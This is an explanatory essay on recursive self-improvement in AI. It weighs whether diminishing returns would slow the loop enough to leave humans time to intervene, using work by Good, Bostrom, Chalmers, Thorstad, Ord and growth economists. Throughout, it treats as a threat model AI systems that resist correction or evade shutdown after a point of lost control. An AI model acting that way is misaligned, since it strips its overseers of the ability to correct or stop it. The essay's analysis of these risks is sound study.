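# Diminishing Returns in Self-Improving AI and the Time Left for Human Intervention

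## The self-improvement loop and the question it raises

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) use their own systems to help build the next ones. Better systems give better help, so each improvement could lead to more. How far this could go depends on whether each gain in machine intelligence is harder to achieve than the last. The danger depends partly on whether people can still correct or stop the systems along the way. Discussion of both questions goes back to the British mathematician Irving John Good, who worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs.

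Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, quotes the paragraph that made the essay famous, in which Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good concludes that people would then need to invent nothing more, provided the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", but some later quotations leave out this condition.

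Machines that design better machines do not necessarily produce an intelligence explosion. Suppose the first machine takes one year to design a successor 10% better than itself, the successor takes two years to make the next 10% improvement, and the machine after that takes four. Every machine is a better designer than the one before, as Good supposed, but progress keeps slowing. His conclusion needs the further assumption, which he did not state, that each machine can make the next improvement at least as easily as its predecessor made the last one. The philosopher David Chalmers later called a version of this assumption the "proportionality thesis", which *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) records as the claim that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Economists have made the same objection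 to Good in their own terms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some part of the process becomes a bottleneck.

Good himself considered a possible limit in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). He imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, then, for a small percentage more, a baby Newton, which people would educate and ask to design a larger and more economical machine. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He allowed that there might be a "ceiling", with machines translating and retrieving information at great speed but otherwise doing uninspired work, though he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. An associate editor of the book added that some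 scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) made the missing step a quantitative question by asking what return a machine gets from investing its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. He sketched three answers. In an intelligence "fizzle", each equal step in performance takes exponentially more computing power, and the gains from reinvestment soon shrink towards nothing. In a "combustion", AI raises economic growth gradually, and people have some chance to react. In an "explosion", a system improves itself within a short time, without waiting for new chip factories.

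Yudkowsky illustrated such returns with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It doubled that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. With the same factor and no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky did not offer the reactor as evidence about AI, but the example does separate the multiplication factor from one generation to the next from the generation time, which is easy to confuse with it. For AI, the generation time is the time from one system to the successor it helped build.

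### One turn of the loop

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the feedback loop in AI self-improvement can run through AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing equipment together, without any program rewriting its own code. No single machine designs its successor in a present-day AI company.

A turn of the loop begins with an idea, perhaps a change in how a model learns from its data. A person or an AI system writes the code for it. The company tests the change in experiments, usually on small models because a full-size trial would cost too much. Most ideas fail at this stage. The rest go into a long training run that produces a new full-size model, which the company tests for ability and safety. Once the model passes, staff use it for the next round of ideas, code and experiments.

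*When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides this work into engineering (code, infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next). Anthropic also gives each new Claude a small version of the experimental step. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. It repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. The company still saw a large gap between Claude and skilled people in choosing the goal. By September 2026, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development under human supervision, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026).

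Four terms come up often in discussions of the loop. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to produce a model. Inference compute is the amount a finished model uses when it runs, including when it does AI research. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods, which lets developers reach the same ability with less training compute. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models.

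An example on programmer Simon Willison's blog illustrates the effect of algorithmic progress. If a model of a certain intelligence takes 100 units of compute to train, a fourfold improvement in method reduces that to 25. The developer can train the same model with less compute, or use all 100 units to train a model that would previously have needed 400. Such improvements have accumulated quickly. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Finding better methods also takes a lot of compute. The same economists cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

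### What "recursive self-improvement" means

The loop is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI). METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found three main uses of the term. Some writers apply it to any feedback in which a model's abilities help improve models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Anthropic uses it only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Jack Clark, a co-author of Anthropic's account, has elsewhere distinguished this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speedup in AI companies' productivity.

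So two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has arrived. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Fortune that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. That counts as recursive self-improvement in the loosest sense, but recursive self-improvement in Anthropic's sense had not happened when the company published its account in June 2026.

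Other definitions depend on what improves. The forum post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* calls it "easy" when AI researchers develop other, better AI, and "hard" when a system rebuilds itself and keeps its memories and goals. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a stricter test for the whole process, which makes Good's missing step part of the definition. Each system has to help build a successor that needs less work for the next improvement of similar size, or gets more improvement out of the same resources, and the gains have to continue from one system to the next.

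Here, recursive self-improvement means AI doing research that yields better AI, which then does that research better. This definition leaves open whether progress speeds up, since that is the main question. Cunningham and colleagues also leave it open by asking about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs.

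### The hopeful argument

If gains in intelligence get harder to come by, the loop might slow down of its own accord and leave people time to deal with what it has produced. As an argument, this hope has four premises:

1. Gains get harder: each further gain in ability costs more research effort than the last.
2. They get harder fast enough to slow the loop, because difficulty outgrows the extra research ability that each successor brings.
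3. The slowing comes before the point of lost control, the stage after which people can no longer correct, restrict or shut down a system that resists.
4. The time this leaves is long enough, and people use it.

Ordinary experience supports premise (1). *From Grind to Grasp* cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found research effort rising and research productivity falling across a range of industries, products and firms. Yudkowsky's fizzle gives a reason to believe premise (2). If the space of possible designs is exponentially vast and the easy discoveries come first, even a much cleverer searcher will soon find little. Salvaggio (2026) gives another reason in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Recent models have improved most on tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as code, and he doubts that these gains extend to the other abilities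 a self-improving system would need. Anthropic says that governments and societies would have the most time to adapt if the current trend stalled, though the company thinks this unlikely.

The premises are easy to confuse, so an invented example helps to separate them. Suppose a company builds six successive AI systems, each more capable than the last by the same amount. Each system takes twice as much work to build as the one before. The systems also do more work per month as they improve, until the company runs out of chips and the monthly total stops rising.

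| Successor | Work needed (units) | Work done per month | Months taken | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 12 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Third | 24 | 8 | 3 | 13 |
| Fourth | 48 | 12 | 4 | 17 |
| Fifth | 96 | 12 | 8 | 25 |
| Sixth | 192 | 12 | 16 | 41 |

Gains get harder at every step, so premise (1) holds throughout. For the first 13 months the loop still speeds up, because the systems' output grows faster than the difficulty. *From Grind to Grasp* describes in general terms how improvements can demand more work while progress accelerates in calendar time. After the third successor the loop slows sharply, so premise (2) also holds. But if the third successor is already beyond human control, the slowdown comes too late and premise (3) is false, even though a graph of the company's progress would show a textbook slowdown.

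If the point of lost control is instead at the sixth successor, the slowing comes first, and 28 months separate the third system from the sixth. Whether that is enough depends on when people notice that something is wrong. If the first recognisable warning comes with the fifth successor, 16 months remain to agree on a response and carry it out. The intervention window is this interval between the first recognisable warning and the point of lost control, and premise (4) is a claim about its length and about human conduct. If ability reached a plateau below the point of lost control, a level that further effort hardly raises, there would be no deadline for as long as the plateau lasted.

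### The opposing argument

People who expect the loop to run away can accept that research gets harder, provided the researchers improve faster than the difficulty grows. Yudkowsky's case for this begins with human evolution, which did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Since then people have invented agriculture, science and computers, but they have not been able to use these to make their brains bigger or faster. A machine could reinvest its gains in improving its own intelligence. It could also look for ways around an obstacle, whereas a pile of uranium cannot remove a control rod. Yudkowsky admits that the evolutionary comparison is loose. Evolution and engineering search in different ways, so steady returns in one do not guarantee steady returns in the other. The point about reinvestment is harder to dismiss,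 because AI companies already do a version of it.

If the loop does slow, there is no obvious reason it would do so at or below human ability. Good suggested in 1962 that the body may limit human intelligence, because the head may already be about as large as it can be without making a person top-heavy. Machines have no such constraint, so a plateau could lie well above the level at which people lose control. The time left to intervene may also be less useful than it looks. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, argues in the Fortune article that the loop gets faster as AI takes over more of it, because AI works much faster than people. Anthropic adds that earlier systems for verifying arms agreements took decades to build.

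The hopeful argument depends on all four premises. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gives the whole argument only a 41% chance. The opposing argument requires only one of those premises to be false, but it also depends on some system resisting being stopped, or doing serious harm before anyone can step in. Good's docile machine would do neither, so losing the ability to stop a system that resists would not be a disaster if every system were like Good's. People could also decide to halt the loop while they are still in control, whether or not the research has become any harder.

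## What "diminishing returns to intelligence" can mean

The hopeful argument starts from the claim that gains in machine intelligence get harder to achieve. This claim can mean three things, all of which computer chess can illustrate. Returns to effort diminish when programmers have to work harder for each further improvement to a chess program. Returns to computing power diminish when each doubling of computing power makes the program play only a little better. Returns in use are what a smarter system can do that a less smart one cannot, and they diminish when a program already wins 99 games in 100 and has almost nothing left to gain from playing better.

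Poor returns of one kind do not imply poor returns of another. Yudkowsky notes that an unchanged chess program needs exponentially more computing power to keep improving at a steady rate. But programmers got better play from less computing power by writing better programs. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of around 2,700 and performed 11.8 billion operations a second, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 with 2.4 billion.

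Premises (1) and (2) of the hopeful argument concern returns to effort. Returns in use matter more for how much harm a runaway loop could do than for how fast it runs. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, thinks returns in use are poor. In a 2018 blog post for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), he pointed out that a ten-billion-fold improvement in computing had not made people ten billion times happier. People have to turn computing power into things they value, such as health, and he sees sharply diminishing returns whenever they try. But his example concerns faster computers running programs that people wrote, not greater intelligence. Yudkowsky compares humans with chimpanzees. Humans have roughly four times the cortical volume and, in many important respects, get far more than four times the results, though he attributes much of the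 difference to better-organised brains and not just larger ones.

### What the scaling laws measured

Researchers have measured returns to computing power directly in language models. From 2020 onwards, Jared Kaplan and others found that a model's test loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, follows a power law. Each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by the same percentage. With an exponent of 0.05, for example, ten times the computing power cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the computing power. Similar laws hold for model size and the amount of training data. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) discusses this work as part of a wider case against an intelligence explosion.

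These are heavily diminishing returns, and a shortage of any one input can hold back the rest. But test loss does not show which tasks a model can do, and as Thorstad acknowledges, particular abilities sometimes appear abruptly as models grow. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, observes that many recent gains have come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practises on tasks whose answers a program can check. The 2020 laws describe prediction error, so they do not give the returns to this kind of training. Where no program can check the answers, Ord thinks performance might level off however much computing power a developer has.

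### Costs more, takes longer, stops

The philosopher Nick Bostrom related effort to progress with a formula in *Superintelligence* (2014). As Thorstad sets it out, the rate at which intelligence changes equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort is needed for one more unit of intelligence. So the time the next unit takes is recalcitrance divided by optimization power.

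Gains cost more whenever recalcitrance rises. They take longer only if recalcitrance rises faster than optimization power. They stop if, above some level, no amount of effort yields another unit. Bostrom supposes that a system's optimization power is proportional to its intelligence, I. The outcome then depends on how recalcitrance changes as I grows:

| Recalcitrance | Cost of the next unit | Time for the next unit | Growth of intelligence |
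|---|---|---|---|
| Falls like 1/I | Falls | Falls | Singular: infinite at a finite date |
| Stays constant | Stays the same | Falls | Exponential |
| Rises like √I | Rises | Falls | Like the square of time |
| Rises like I | Rises | Stays the same | Linear |
| Rises like I² | Rises | Rises | Like the square root of time |
| Becomes infinite at some level | Rises | Eventually rises without limit | Plateau |

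If recalcitrance grows as √I, each gain in intelligence requires more effort than the last but takes less time. If it grows as I², each gain takes longer than the last, but intelligence still eventually passes any given level, so this kind of slowdown would delay the point at which humans lose control without removing it.

In Bostrom's model, recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, so intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. He justifies this by noting that computing systems have roughly doubled in capacity every 18 months. If constant effort produced those doublings, the effort needed for each additional unit of capacity fell in inverse proportion to the capacity already reached. Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant, since by one economic estimate it took 18 times as much research to double the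 capacity of chips in 2014 as in 1971. He adds that doubling a machine's hardware does not double its intelligence. Both corrections raise recalcitrance, and if they are right, Bostrom's model does not even give exponential growth.

Bostrom also names some easy gains that might be available to the first human-level system, such as adding hardware or quickly reading the Library of Congress. A reader in the online discussion *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics* asked why such a system would not already have read most of the internet on its way to human level. The reader was right about language models, which developers train on enormous amounts of text from the start.

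### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, had earlier turned Good's paragraph into an argument with three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person, within centuries.
2. If there is, there will be AI+, more intelligent than the most intelligent person, within decades after that.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse, again within decades.

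Each premise assumes that no "defeater" intervenes, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest in building the next machine.

For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that people could in principle emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce geniuses. Machine learning, by contrast, is an "extendible" method because developers can improve the learning algorithm and keep training.

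Chalmers needs the proportionality thesis for the third premise, which rests on Good's series of machines that each design a better one. The thesis means that a system 10% more intelligent than its maker can design a successor at least 10% more intelligent than any its maker could have designed. He considers that this might fail because a 10% gain might lead to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The table compares that case with proportional gains and with gains that shrink more slowly, all starting from an intelligence of 100.

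| Generation | Gains stay at 10% | Gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%… | Gains of 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%… |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133 | 118.4 | 119.3 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 | 133 |
| 100 | 1.4 million | 121.4 | 167 |

If the gains halve each time, no machine's intelligence exceeds 121.4. If they shrink as in the last column, intelligence has no ceiling, although it takes more than 600 generations to double. Shrinking gains therefore lead to a plateau only if they shrink fast enough.

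Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument. He answers that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what gets designed, and gives the example of Alan Turing, who designed a computer where an average person would have designed nothing of importance. He also weakens the thesis his argument requires. It does not have to hold forever, since gains of 10% per generation produce a hundredfold increase in 49 generations. It also does not have to be about intelligence, and could be about any ability, such as programming, if having more of it proportionately increases the power to build systems that have it. But an explosion in programming ability would matter only to the extent that other abilities, such as science or warfare, rise with it.

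### Yudkowsky's returns on reinvestment

Yudkowsky uses the term "returns on cognitive reinvestment" for what a machine gains by investing its intelligence in itself. In his formula for a "fizzle", a system puts an amount of work w into improving itself and gets back log(w). It adds this to its work and gets back log(w + log(w)), and so on. If w is 100, the first return is 4.61 and the second is 4.65 (using natural logarithms), and after that the return hardly changes.

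He doubts that any single law of returns holds everywhere. Intel's research spending grew exponentially with each generation of chips, but chip speed also grew exponentially, and faster. In science, he suspects that exponentially growing investment has produced only a roughly constant amount of progress per year. He concludes that people should work out what causes each of these curves instead of choosing one and applying it to AI.

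The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to a time when a $1,000 computer would have a billion times the power of a human brain. Yudkowsky once asked him why progress would keep to its old timetable if minds that powerful were designing the chips. The historical pace depends on how fast human engineers think as well as on how hard chips are to improve. Suppose a doubling of speed takes 18 months of engineers' thinking. If the engineers run on the chips they design, then after the first doubling they can do the same amount of thinking in nine months. Yudkowsky did not offer this as a forecast, but it shows a gap in arguments from past trends. A steady trend records how quickly researchers of fixed ability worked through a problem, and researchers whose ability grows would work through the same problem at a different pace.

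He expects a self-improving system without outside help either to get stuck early, as every such system had by 2013, or to start improving rapidly. He allows for a narrow range in between, where a system improves slowly and steadily, but thinks its progress would soon become rapid. Progress at present-day AI companies is not a direct test of this, since people still do part of the research.

### Thorstad's objections

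Thorstad thinks that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom comes close to justifying the growth their arguments need. The claim that intelligence will grow exponentially or faster through many orders of magnitude is extraordinary and requires extraordinary evidence. Fast growth often ends. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model predicted that it would reach infinity in 2026. The United Nations instead expects it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

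He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs, and in the 2000s to less than one. He argues that using AIs as researchers does not help, because the difficulty comes from the problem and not from who is working on it. This is a convincing defence of premise (1). It supports premise (2) less well, because the pace of discovery also depends on how many researchers there are and how good they are.

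Thorstad also points to bottlenecks and physical limits. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Such a bottleneck limits how fast improvement happens but not how far it can eventually go. Physical limits could stop a particular line of improvement altogether. The best chips, for example, already use transistors only about ten atoms wide.

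Thorstad replies to Chalmers that Turing is one data point, from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He also says Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer. Chalmers could speak only of design ability, but Thorstad says it is not obvious that Turing's machines had any. That last point is out of date, because AI systems now do a good part of the design work at the companies that build them, but the objection to relying on one early example still stands.

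Two responses to philosophers' criticisms put forward a more modest version of the singularity hypothesis. *Rebooting the Singularity*, co-written by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, argues that a weak version has much better support than a strong one and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. It also defends the strong version, with evidence that strong growth in machine learning is plausible and a mathematical model of when to expect it. The abstract of a talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, concedes more, granting that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable. But it calls it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety.

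Thorstad does not rule out the modest version. He allows that falling research productivity may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". He disputes the claim that growth will make machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. His objections support the hopeful argument if people would lose control only to a machine of that kind. But if a much smaller advantage would be enough, machines could reach it before the effects he describes had built up.

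### Reading the chess record

Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and he doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who looked at chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In every case, computing power had grown exponentially and performance only linearly.

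Felten had used the chess part of this evidence to argue against Good. His CITP post shows chess programs' Elo ratings rising in a nearly straight line for over 30 years, while hardware and algorithms both improved exponentially. On the Elo scale, a player rated 100 points above another should win 64% of their games. Felten supposes that designing machines is like playing chess, so that exponential growth in a machine's intelligence produces only linear growth in its design performance. The growth rate of intelligence would then be proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, and after a time T intelligence would have grown roughly like T log T.

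That is barely faster than linear growth, since doubling T from 1,000 to 2,000 multiplies T log T by 2.2. But Felten's machines keep improving, and they add slightly more each year than the year before. In Yudkowsky's fizzle, which also assumes logarithmic returns, improvement stalls almost at once. This is because Felten's gains accumulate, whereas each round of the fizzle starts again from the same w and adds only the latest return. So whether improvement slows or stops depends on whether the gains accumulate, as well as on the returns being logarithmic.

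The straight line itself depends on the choice of scale. Ord explains that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. A program that gains Elo points at a steady rate is multiplying its odds at a steady rate. Suppose one gains 200 points every five years on an opponent that never improves, and leave draws aside:

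| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Share of games won | Average games per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 5 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% | 4.2 |
| 10 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% | 11 |
| 15 | 600 | 32 to 1 | 97% | 33 |
| 20 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% | 101 |

The same program, playing the same games, improves linearly when measured in Elo points, exponentially when measured by its odds of winning, and with diminishing returns when measured by the share of games it wins.

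This is a serious difficulty for Felten's argument. If a designer's performance resembles chess strength measured in odds, then multiplying the input by some factor also multiplies the output by a fixed factor. The growth rate of intelligence then depends on a power of intelligence, not on its logarithm. Depending on the power, growth could be slower than exponential, exponential, or fast enough to reach infinity in a finite time. We can't tell which from the chess record, because it doesn't show which scale, if either, describes the ability to design machines. Ord's point removes an argument against an explosion but doesn't show that one is likely. Felten himself claimed only that the possibility of diminishing returns casts doubt on Good's "unquestionably".

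### Which conclusions survive a change of scale

Chalmers anticipated this problem, writing that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He therefore limits the argument to measures that fit people's intuitive idea of intelligence. But intuition may not be enough to choose a measure. In the *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics* discussion, a reader asked whether a faster computer is twice as smart because it calculates twice as many square roots, or smarter by a fixed amount because it can predict the weather a few days further ahead.

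Ord shows that whether progress is linear or exponential, and whether returns are increasing or diminishing, depends on the measure. If a measure grows exponentially, for example, its logarithm grows linearly. Super-exponential growth may also disappear on a logarithmic scale. Singular growth does not, because if a quantity passes every finite level by a certain date, so does its logarithm. Singular growth also carries over between any two measures that are "similar" in Ord's sense, which means that if either grows without bound, so does the other.

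An infinity in a trend can come from the choice of measure. Ord compares a machine's mean time between failures, which is how long it runs on average before it makes a mistake, with the percentage of answers it gets right. If the mean time between failures goes to infinity on some date, the percentage reaches 100, which is not impossible. Physicists' equations gave a similar infinity at the event horizon of a black hole, and it took decades to establish that it came from their choice of coordinates and not from anything in nature.

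A plateau can be just as misleading. In the earlier table, the machines whose gains halve each time level off at 121.4. If each is scored instead by 1 divided by its distance from 121.4, the score roughly doubles every generation, without limit. The order of the machines, the dates they appear, and the date one first manages a given task are the same on either scale. Premises (3) and (4) are safer if stated in those terms. For example, "before any system can evade a shutdown" means the same thing on every scale, unlike "before intelligence doubles".

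### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is now the most often cited measure of the pace of AI progress. It is the length of task that an AI system completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the system itself takes.

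Thorstad complained in 2024 that nobody had produced a plausible measure of intelligence with consistent exponential growth. The time horizon is a candidate. According to Ord, time horizons on routine professional computer tasks have grown exponentially in recent years, and perhaps faster. But this growth is exponential only on the time horizon's own scale, and Ord regards the measure as somewhat like a mean time between failures. Suppose, to simplify, that a system is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of human-equivalent work. With a horizon of one hour, it completes half of all one-hour tasks. Each doubling of the horizon then adds less to its success rate on those tasks, which rises to 71% at two hours, 84% at four, 92% at eight and 96% at sixteen.

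An infinite time horizon would therefore mean that a system did the kinds of task in METR's collection with perfect reliability at any length, not that it was infinitely intelligent. Ord points out that such a system might still be worse than people at learning on the job, learning from few examples or being creative, and that another system might solve much harder problems with much less computing power. METR's tasks also go up to only 16 hours of human work, and the organisation says that the current version of the collection cannot be used to estimate horizons beyond that.

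A longer horizon also doesn't necessarily make the loop faster. The horizon measures how much work a system can do before it goes wrong, and Ord doubts that increasing it would by itself do much to shorten the time from one generation of AI to the next.

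## When feedback outruns growing difficulty

Whether better AI researchers would outpace the growing difficulty of research depends on two rates of growth, and economists have an equation that relates them. The economist Charles Jones developed it to explain economic growth. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), he objected to models in which having more researchers makes the economy grow permanently faster, because they did not fit the record of industrialised economies. Over the 20th century, the number of researchers grew exponentially while economic growth stayed roughly constant, according to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

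In Jones's equation, research gets harder as technology advances. Recent work on AI writes it like this:

Increase in A per month = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant for each researcher's productivity. λ (lambda) reflects how much effort researchers lose by working in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.5, they make only 41% more, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. AI researchers have already found some of the easy ones, which can't be discovered again. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, mentions removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

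The effect of β is easier to see in percentages. Dividing both sides by A gives the form in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*:

Growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

If the number of researchers stays the same, the top of this fraction is fixed while the bottom grows. Each doubling of A then takes 2^β times as long as the one before. With β = 1, a team that doubled A in its first year would need two years for the next doubling and four for the one after. As Ord points out, a fixed workforce cannot sustain even exponential growth. It could produce an explosion only if β were negative, meaning that ideas got easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

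A growing workforce can make up for the difficulty. With β = 1 and λ = 1, the team can keep doubling A every year if it doubles its staff every year. With λ = 0.5, it would have to quadruple its staff every year. This is why long-run growth in Jones's model depends on how fast the population grows.

### Software that supplies its own researchers

A company that has automated its research can add researchers without hiring anyone. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a unit of computing power yields, and let C be the computing power that runs the AI researchers. The amount of research labour is then:

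L = C × A

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how large L could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. In one set of AI research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a workforce of about 20 million automated researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than present ones. If better software halved the computing power needed for a day's research, the same chips could run 40 million. Tadepalli compares such gains to population growth among automated researchers.

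Forethought illustrates the result with invented numbers. A single AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. Each further doubling takes more papers than the last, and the outcome depends on how many more.

| Doubling | AI researchers | If the papers needed triple | If they double | If they grow by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
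| First | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 4 papers, 2 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 8 papers, 2 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |

Research gets harder in all three cases. But the number of researchers doubles each time efficiency does, so progress slows only if the number of papers needed more than doubles. If that number grows by half, each doubling of efficiency takes three-quarters as long as the last. The doubling times then add up to eight months, and efficiency would become infinite at that point if the pattern never changed.

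### The condition for acceleration

The general condition comes from putting C × A in place of L in Jones's equation:

Increase in A per month = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Greater efficiency raises the exponent by λ because it adds researchers, and growing difficulty lowers it by β. If computing power stays fixed, δ × C^λ is a constant, and dividing by A gives:

Growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

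If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, so progress accelerates. If the two are equal, the growth rate stays the same and A grows exponentially. If λ is smaller, progress slows. Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or r, so progress accelerates only when r is above 1.

Even when people do all the research, the ratio r is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research to date doubles. When λ = 1 and A is far above its starting level, Jones's equation makes total research proportional to A^β. With β = 0.5, doubling total research multiplies A by four, which is two doublings, so r is 2. With β = 2, total research has to quadruple to double A once, so r is 0.5. If researchers duplicate some work, λ/β still gives the number of doublings as long as research effort grows at a steady rate. Economists can therefore estimate r from human research,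 before anyone has fully automated the process.

In this model, premise (1) of the hopeful argument, that gains get harder, means β is above 0. Premise (2), that they get harder fast enough to slow the loop, means r is below 1.

"Harder" here means that each percentage gain takes more research. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 41% more research than the last but adds twice as many units of efficiency, so the research needed per unit falls. Bostrom's recalcitrance measures the research needed per unit. This is why his formula gives exponential growth when recalcitrance is constant, while Jones's equation gives it only when each doubling takes twice as much research as the last.

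Here, r means the ratio λ/β, but Ord uses it for the whole exponent of A, 1 + λ − β. Both equal 1 when λ = β and exceed 1 when λ > β, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates. Their values can otherwise differ. With λ = 1 and β = 2, the ratio is 0.5 but Ord's exponent is 0, which means linear growth.

### How the doubling times change

Since the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If researchers lose nothing to duplication, λ is 1, β is 1/r, and the factor becomes 2^(β−1). At r = 0.8, β is 1.25 and each doubling takes 19% longer than the last. At r = 1.2, β is about 0.83 and each doubling takes 11% less time than the last. The table shows how many months it takes to reach various levels of efficiency if the first doubling takes six months.

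| Gain in efficiency | Months at r = 0.8 | Months at r = 1 | Months at r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4-fold | 13 | 12 | 11 |
| 8-fold | 22 | 18 | 16 |
| 16-fold | 32 | 24 | 20 |
| About 1,000-fold | 148 | 60 | 38 |
| About 1 million-fold | 983 | 120 | 50 |
| Infinite | Never | Never | 55 |

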